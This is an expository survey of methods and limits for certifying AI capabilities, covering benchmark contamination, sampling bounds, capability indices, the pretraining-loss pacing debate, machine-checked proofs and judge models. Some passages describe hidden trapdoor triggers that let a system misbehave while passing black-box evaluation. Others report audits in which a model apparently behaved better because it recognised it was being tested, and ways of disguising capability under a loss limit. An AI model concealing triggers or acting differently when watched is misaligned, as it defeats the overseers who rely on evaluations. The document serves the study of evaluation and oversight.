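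The two defects can also reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Passing such a problem is better evidence of a leak than of programming skill.

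OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests let incomplete fixes pass. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

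A certifier cannot just check for contamination and adjust scores for it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. Writing new problems after the model's training ends, or generating them at random as Chaudhary and colleagues did, is safer, although the model may still have memorised the underlying facts.

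Landgrebe and Smith also argue, more broadly, that human intelligence and its surroundings keep changing in ways that no fixed distribution can capture, so good test results don't guarantee future performance. This goes too far as an objection to certificates in general, because a certifier can allow for small shifts in the task weights. It has more force against a certificate meant to cover ten years of work in a changing profession, since nobody can say how far the weights will shift.

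### Many environments at once

A certifier can prepare for different uses by testing the examinee under several task distributions. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) calculated how many tests this takes. Their certifier has *m* environments, each with its own task distribution, and wants to estimate the examinee's average error in all of them at once, to within a margin ε.

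If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to *m*/ε². The proof uses an examinee that errs slightly more or slightly less than half the time in each environment, with the direction chosen independently at random for each one. Determining the direction in one environment takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, and those tests give no information about the others. Wu and colleagues showed that the number of tests is of the same order even if the certifier only needs the error rate in the worst environment, because any of them might be the worst.

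Real environments usually overlap. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use an office assistant for the same ten kinds of task, but in different proportions. To certify it for all of them, a certifier can build one pool of tests and reweight the results for each hospital. If discharge letters make up 10 percent of the pool but 30 percent of a hospital's work, each letter counts three times for that hospital. Each appointment booking counts half if bookings make up 10 percent of the pool but 5 percent of the hospital's work.

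On average the reweighted result is correct for every hospital, but large weights make it noisy. Wu and colleagues measure this noise with the χ²-radius (chi-squared radius). For a pool *q* and an environment *p*, they first calculate

χ²(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *q*(*z*) × (*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) − 1)², summed over all tasks *z*

The value is zero if the pool matches the environment exactly, and large if the environment often uses tasks that are rare in the pool. The χ²-radius *V* is the value for the worst-matched environment when the certifier chooses the best possible pool. Wu and colleagues proved that a number of tests proportional to (1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ)/ε² is enough, where δ is the permitted probability of a wrong result.

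The number of environments now appears only inside a logarithm. For the hospitals, a pool with equal shares of the ten kinds of task gives no task a weight above 10, so *V* is at most 9. Under standard bounds, it takes about 2.1 million tests to test each of the 1,000 hospitals separately to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence for all of them together. The shared pool takes about 86,000 tests for the same accuracy and confidence. With a million hospitals instead of 1,000, it would take less than twice as many.

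Wu and colleagues also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable in general, and that the dependence on *V* is unavoidable provided that no environment concentrates too heavily on tasks that are extremely rare in the pool. Whether a cleverer method could do better without that condition remains open. If there are infinitely many environments, the certifier can test a finite set of representatives chosen so that every environment differs only slightly from one of them.

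All these results assume that the certifier knows the task distribution in every environment. To reweight discharge letters for a hospital, the certifier has to know that they make up, say, 30 percent of its work and that its letters resemble those in the pool. If nobody has used the product yet, the certifier can only guess at those numbers.

### Claims about every task

Worst-case claims are much harder to test. Wu and colleagues studied them with Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that take a string of *k* bits as input. The circuit's output is 1 if the examinee gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The certifier may query any inputs, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and must then estimate the total number of failures to within *M*. The theorem is that no method can do this with a success probability of at least two thirds for every small circuit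 if the number of queries *T* satisfies

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*k* − 2)

The proof uses a fair coin toss to choose between two examinees, one flawless and one that fails only on a randomly placed block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs. Under the condition above, the certifier's queries have at most a 1 in 4 chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, either examinee would have given the same answers. An estimate of *M* or less is then wrong by more than *M* for the faulty examinee, and a higher estimate is wrong by more than *M* for the flawless one. So the certifier is wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8, which is more than the permitted third.

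A certifier might test a system that adds two whole numbers below about a billion. Each number takes 30 bits, so an input has 60 bits and there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs. If the certifier makes 100 billion queries and a faulty version of the system fails on 2,000,001 consecutive inputs, the chance that at least one query hits the faulty block is about 17 percent. More than four times out of five, the certifier sees only correct sums and cannot tell the faulty system from a flawless one.

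On average, though, the faulty system is very reliable, failing on fewer than two in a trillion inputs. If a million people each gave it 100 random sums a day, together they would see one failure about every 16 years. By the rule of three, 100 billion random tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 3 in 100 billion, which is about 17 times this system's rate and so too high to exclude the fault. Most customers would be unaffected, but the fault would matter to a bank whose account numbers happened to fall inside the block, or if an attacker knew where the block was.

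Even a simple circuit can hide such a fault, because it only has to check whether the input falls within a given range. A rule that admits only simple examinees therefore would not exclude it. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, but they proved theirs only for circuits. They also did not show that ordinary training produces isolated faults of this kind. Their theorem is about what a certifier can guarantee when such faults are possible.

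For some families of examinees, a few tests are enough. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the input bits in a fixed selection are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a certifier knows that the examinee's pattern of failures is a parity function, where 1 means failure. If the selection is empty, the examinee never fails. Otherwise, it fails on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the problem with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and 20 with a probability of about 1 in a million.

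The test is easy because any examinee in this family that fails at all fails often, so a certifier who has ruled out frequent failures has ruled out all failures. This is true even though there are about 10¹⁸ different parity functions on 60-bit inputs. It is harder to justify the assumption that the examinee belongs to this family. No one would expect a language model's mistakes to form a parity function, but a weaker regularity might still help, such as a tendency for scores on different tasks to rise and fall together.

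### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

Sampling gives a misleading average when the failures lie where users go and testers don't. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in its tests, but whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. Srivastava compares two systems that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs. Let *a* be the share of triggers in the tests and *b* their share in use, and let *L* be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others in the unsafe system. A certifier draws *n* random tests and estimates the average loss in use. For at least one of the two systems, the estimate will be off, on average, by at least

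(*bL*/4) × (1 − *a*)ⁿ

The factor (1 − *a*)ⁿ is the probability that the tests contain no trigger, as in the derivation of the rule of three, in which case the certifier cannot distinguish the systems. If snow appears in 1 of 10,000 test scenes and the certifier runs 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing none. For a car that always fails in snow and never elsewhere, and a buyer who drives only in snow, the average error is then at least 22 percentage points. Srivastava calculates that a certifier needs 2,996 tests to have a 95 percent chance of encountering a 1-in-1,000 trigger at least once, which matches the rule of three.

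The remedy in this example is obvious, because anyone who thinks of snow can order tests in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers an adaptive certifier, who can choose any input and use earlier answers to decide what to try next. To defeat this certifier, the proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same small chance *a* of hitting one, however the certifier chooses it. The guaranteed error is then only

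(*aL*/4) × (1 − *na*)

With the numbers from the snow example, this is about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 10,000 times smaller than before. Triggers scattered at random are as hard for ordinary users to find as for the certifier, so on average they come up as rarely in use as in testing, which makes them nearly harmless. A large error remains only if someone on the users' side knows something about the triggers that the certifier doesn't.

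Srivastava supplies that knowledge with an assumption from cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, except for someone who holds a secret key. In the construction, every input consists of a request and a code, and the system misbehaves if applying the function to the code produces the request. A random pair almost never does this. Someone with the key can calculate the right code for any request, so the misbehaviour can occur every time in use, while a certifier with realistic computing power has practically no chance of finding it. (A secret password would also fool the certifier, but anyone who saw it once could reuse it with other requests. Here every request needs a new code.)

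The certifier must also be unable to calculate the function in the forward direction, because otherwise it could pick any code, calculate the matching request and trigger the misbehaviour at once. The result therefore applies to a system in which somebody has deliberately built a hidden check and kept its details secret. It gives no reason to expect such a check in a system nobody has tampered with. A certifier with white-box access could search for the check inside the model, and Srivastava analyses that case separately.

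### Which examinees are possible

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme examinee of this kind, a machine that converses with a judge by typing for an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can pass any test of that length, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

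A certificate that Block's machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour would be true, but extending the claim to two hours would make it false, because the machine's stored conversations end after one hour. No hour-long test could have revealed this limit.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that no such machine could exist. If a judge can choose among 1,000 plausible remarks at each turn, there are 10⁸¹ possible sequences after 27 turns, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber added that signals take time to cross a huge store, so a machine that must answer promptly can use only a limited amount of space. He calculated that the longest test a memorising machine could pass is too short to count as a serious conversation test.

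Block had anticipated the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He answered that he was making a point about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. Shieber's reply is more useful to a certifier, who will only meet machines that somebody can build. If a system keeps up a long, unpredictable conversation, the certifier can rule out that it is reading its answers from a complete table.

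But Shieber's argument doesn't work when the questions are predictable, because a system could store the answers. A table of the 500 fixes for SWE-bench Verified would fit on a phone. His argument also doesn't rule out the adding machine with a hidden block of failures, which takes only two comparisons to implement, or a system with a secret code, which takes a small program. To rule those out without looking inside the system, a certifier needs evidence about how systems of that kind fail. If their errors on some tasks usually come with errors on many others, the tests are more likely to reveal a hidden weakness.

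## Treating capability as one underlying quantity

A school that admits pupils on their maths and English results can usually expect them to do well in history too, because exam results in different subjects tend to rise and fall together. Similarly, a language model that beats another at programming problems will usually beat it at biology questions. Statisticians can describe this pattern by assuming that one hidden quantity, capability, affects the result of every test. If this assumption holds, a certifier can estimate a model's capability from a few tests and use it to predict scores on tests the model has never taken. Random sampling can't do that for tasks outside the distribution the sample came from.

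### Predicting an untaken test

Item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have sat different exams, turns the assumption into a formula. The research group Epoch AI used a common version of it to combine several mathematics benchmarks in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The probability that an examinee answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

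Here θ (theta) is the examinee's capability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success rises with capability. An examinee whose capability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Statisticians can't observe these numbers directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many questions.

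Suppose older models' results have already provided the slopes and difficulties of three tests, and all questions within a test are equally hard. The programming test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the biology test a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, and the law test a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.5. A new model scores 73 percent in programming and 60 percent in biology, and has not taken the law test. Solving the formula for θ gives

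θ = *b* + ln(P/(1 − P)) / *a*

The programming score gives θ = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0, and the biology score gives θ = 0.6 + ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 1.0. Because the two estimates agree, the certifier can use θ = 1 in the formula for the law test. The model should then score 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27 percent.

This prediction is imprecise even if the formula is exactly right. If the certifier had only the programming score, from 100 questions, the 95 percent margin of error for θ would be about ±0.44, so the predicted law score could be anywhere from 13 to 47 percent.

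The formula may also be wrong for this model. If the model had scored 90 percent in biology instead of 60, its biology score would imply a θ of 2.8 and a law score of 93 percent, while its programming score would still imply a law score of 27 percent, so no single θ would fit both results. A higher θ means a higher expected score on every test with a positive slope, so all such tests should rank any two models in the same order, apart from chance. If one model is clearly better at programming and another is clearly better at law, one number per model cannot account for both results.

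### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Most benchmarks can separate models only for a short time. Two weak models may both score near zero on a hard test, and two strong ones near 100 percent on an easy test, even if one model in each pair is much better. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each of about 200 models a capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. The method uses existing scores, so it needs no new test runs.

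Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it scales so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scores 152, with a confidence interval from 149 to 157. Microsoft's small model Phi-1.5 scores 85, with an interval from 33 to 100. Its interval is probably so wide because few of the benchmarks are easy enough to separate very weak models.

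Ho and colleagues found the resulting ranking plausible and consistent with their experience of using the models. A certifier would want a stricter check, such as fitting the index without some of the known scores and then comparing its predictions with them. The ranking of models is also easier to defend than the distances between them. Stretching part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would leave every predicted score unchanged, so a ten-point gap need not mean the same thing at 90 as at 150.

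METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead measures difficulty by how long human programmers take to complete a task, then estimates the length of task that a model can handle. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Item response models have the same weakness. As a score approaches 100 percent, ln(P/(1 − P)) grows without limit, so a perfect score gives only a lower bound on capability. Harder tasks would solve the problem, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

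### One factor or several

Researchers have used factor analysis, the method behind psychologists' theories of human intelligence, to estimate how many underlying quantities explain language models' scores. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance in performance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

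The two results are compatible, since one factor can explain most of the variation and still leave out differences that matter. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the common factor explains 85 percent of the variance, predictions from that factor will typically miss by 20 × √0.15, or about 8 points. A certifier could use such predictions to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to decide whether a model succeeds at 95 percent of tasks or 90.

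Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the single difficulty with 18 ratings. Each rating describes how much a task requires of one thing, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A question about inheritance tax might require a lot of specialised knowledge but hardly any spatial reasoning. A language model assigned the ratings using written rubrics. The researchers applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks, then used the ratings to predict whether a model would succeed at each question.

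The main advantage for a certifier is that the ratings come from the task itself, so a certifier can predict performance on a task that no model has attempted. With item response theory, a certifier can't predict a score on a new test until other models have taken it, because their results determine its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' predictions from rated demands beat those of two kinds of program that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the predictor's training.

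Microsoft's summary of the work put the prediction accuracy at about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. That figure has to be judged against the model's success rate. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80 percent of the time. The approach fails if a task depends on something that none of the 18 scales covers, or if the model that rates the tasks misjudges what they require.

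### When a new model breaks the pattern

Correlations between scores describe the models that were tested and may not hold for the next one. Among children aged 5 to 15, the better spellers are also the faster runners because older children are better at both, but spelling lessons don't make a child run faster. Language models' scores may rise together for a similar reason, since larger models trained on more text tend to be better at nearly everything. Size can't fully explain the pattern, because Ilić found only a moderate correlation (0.49) between a model's size and the general factor. Still, a developer who improves a model without making it larger or training it on more text may raise only some of its scores.

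In the worked example, the developer might train the model on thousands of new programming exercises until its programming score rises from 73 to 95 percent. That score alone would put θ at 2.9 and predict a law score of 95 percent. If the exercises taught the model nothing about law, its law score would still be 27 percent. The model really has become a better programmer, so this isn't contamination. The only error is the inference from programming to law.

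Epoch AI found signs of such uneven progress when it compared four measures of capability. Progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Developers can therefore train models for this work with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without external tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this measure, but it had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed one.

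An industry-wide trend can also mislead a certifier about one company. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best ECI scores accelerated in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Someone who used the industry trend in early 2025 to forecast Anthropic's next model would have assumed a speed-up that Anthropic's models had not yet shown.

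Weaknesses are hardest to notice in abilities that none of an index's tests require. Hendrycks and colleagues found a severe deficit in long-term memory, but it would not affect a model's score on an index that didn't test long-term memory. Lee makes the broader complaint that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers. At work, people often have to figure out what needs doing and deal with colleagues whose goals change, and they may disagree about whether the job was done well. Adding more self-contained tasks to an index makes the score more precise but provides little evidence about this kind of work.

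### The dispute over pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, or equivalently by perplexity, which can be measured without ordinary tasks. He regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He proposed that laboratories agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

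To calculate the loss, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing that token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

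In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the advantages that Pachocki listed for loss as a measure. Loss summarizes broad capability in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmark scores. It may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

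OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40 to 47 percent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

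It is hard to tell how much of this acceleration is real. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admitted the test text was small. thezvi doubted Ord's explanation but did not rule it out. The same data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's public index rose from about 126 to 152. A certifier relying on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

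Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But his first objection was that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect what a model learns at that stage.

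Kaplan supported the objection with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reported them, with Epoch AI's public scores for comparison. The two companies measured loss on different texts and in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index (interval) |
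|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 (138–143) |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index range from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap on the public index either, so this result doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's index. But the two indices aren't fully independent. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its version from Epoch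 AI's software and public data, and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A low loss is therefore some evidence for a floor claim, but a limit on capability requires a ceiling claim. Even as a floor, loss is hard to translate into particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

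Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should. They could, for example, change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add a training objective besides predicting the next token. The model could still end up just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. To lower its score on an index like the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

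Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme case in which a model never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one such token in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a company might have ordinary reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to stop training on next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

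Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. His evidence came from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later training stages together. The average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit.

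The dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan is narrow and concerns how much a limit should depend on loss. Pachocki had himself listed the neglect of progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing laboratories as problems, and he had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

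Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on texts published after its training data ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts ECI score from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (35 to 75 percent).

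If that relationship held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov's result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages or a mixture of other texts instead of code. This weakens another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's curve might reflect a growing emphasis on code in training. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the scores, but 19 models are a small sample, and none came from a company whose pretraining was subject to a limit. Such a company would have a strong reason to put more money and computing power into reinforcement learning, and its models might then improve faster at a fixed loss than those in Ivanov's sample did.

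## Grading work the certifier could not have done

Every method so far relies on scores, which are only as good as the grading behind them. Grading is easiest when the grader could have done the work. The certifier of a very capable system often could not have done it, but for some kinds of task a much weaker grader is good enough.

### When a weaker grader is enough

A certifier can start from the answer and build the question from it. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers on a laptop and ask the examinee to recover them from the product. Factoring the product may be far beyond the certifier, but it can mark the reply by comparing it with the original primes. Chaudhary and colleagues' medical questions worked in a similar way, because their program took the question and the answer from the same database. In an ordinary exam, a marker without the knowledge can use a key written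 by someone who had it, but people can't write a key for questions that nobody has answered.

Some answers are easy to check even if nobody knew them beforehand. A school may need weeks to find a timetable for 1,000 pupils, but a program can check in seconds that no pupil has to be in two rooms at once. Hidden tests for code are checks of this kind, but mechanical checks can reject correct work, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

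For other tasks, such as winning a chess game, the certifier can wait for the result. A certifier can grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). If a system gives each of 100 events a probability of 90 percent and 90 of them happen, its average score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a system that always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. Scoring forecasts this way requires no knowledge of the subject. Waiting is less useful for grading a choice between two plans, since nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out.

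### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mechanical grading has gone furthest in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's *kernel*, its core checking program, verifies every step. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes this check establishes its statement even if nobody reads the proof.

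Lean's users and developers certified the result within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Using several checkers was sensible because a soundness bug could let a proof of something false pass, and Lean has had such a bug, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, points out.

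No proof checker can tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a plausible attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2, which holds for all nonnegative *a* and *b*. If a formal version covers only numbers of at least 1, its proof will pass the checker but won't show anything about *a* = 0.5.

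Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

There was no such statement to rely on for OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts had to decide whether OpenAI had proved that the quantum version of the theory exists, as it had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, described their work as checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee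 wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues concluded that, for a problem like this, the hard part is judging whether the theorem is the right one, because a computer can check whether the proof is valid.

The experts had much less to do than find the proof, or even read it, but they still needed deep knowledge of the subject. The statement alone can be very long. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully.

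Certifiers can also go wrong by assuming that any Lean code attached to a paper proves the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who counted all 290 as proved in Lean would have been wrong about roughly one in eight. Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar gap when they audited ten projects aimed at multiplying large whole numbers faster. The platform marked five as proved, but only three had established the full claim, while the other two had proved special cases with fixed numbers.

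A certifier might ask an AI model to compare the formal statement with the original. Mickus and Petkevičius quote results from LeanTrail, a tool for matching papers with Lean code. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code captured a result, it was wrong 17.9 percent of the time because the formal statement was too weak. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake in that test, but it recognised only 52.4 percent of the results that the code captured.

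A checked proof establishes one theorem but is weak evidence of how the system would do on the next problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on a model that OpenAI had not released, found the Navier–Stokes result. The proof shows that this set-up could solve that problem, but to estimate a success rate, a certifier would also need to know which other problems the company had tried. If a company attempts 1,000 open problems and publishes 20 flawless proofs, the success rate is 2 percent, but a reader who sees only the 20 proofs can't calculate it.

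### Judge models

People can grade open-ended work such as a business strategy, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use judge models instead. Krumdick and colleagues (2025) compared judge models' verdicts with those of human graders and found that the models struggled on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving the models a correct answer written by a person helped. A small judge with a good reference answer could even agree with the human graders more than a larger judge that had only a machine-written one.

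A reference answer makes grading more like marking an exam with a key. But people have to write the reference answer, so it is least available for questions that are too hard for them, which are the questions where a certifier needs it most.

Without a reference answer, a certifier can still look for contradictions in a judge's verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected 650 questions and six answers to each. They showed every pair of answers to a judge twice, in opposite orders, and asked which was better. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. The researchers used one set of answers from six models of very different ability, and a harder set in which one model wrote all six.

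| Grader | Contradictions, answers from different models | Contradictions, answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Human graders | 14.5% | 33.2% |

At least one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 12.5 percent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts on the harder set were wrong, and at least 21.8 percent of GPT-5-Chat's. A certifier can calculate these minimums without knowing which answer was better. The human figures are not quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so they include disagreements between people. The models date from 2025, and newer judges may do better. But a certifier who compares two leading systems will often face answers of similar quality, as in the harder set.

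The judges seem to have changed their standards from one pair to the next. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, contradictions fell by 16.1 percent.

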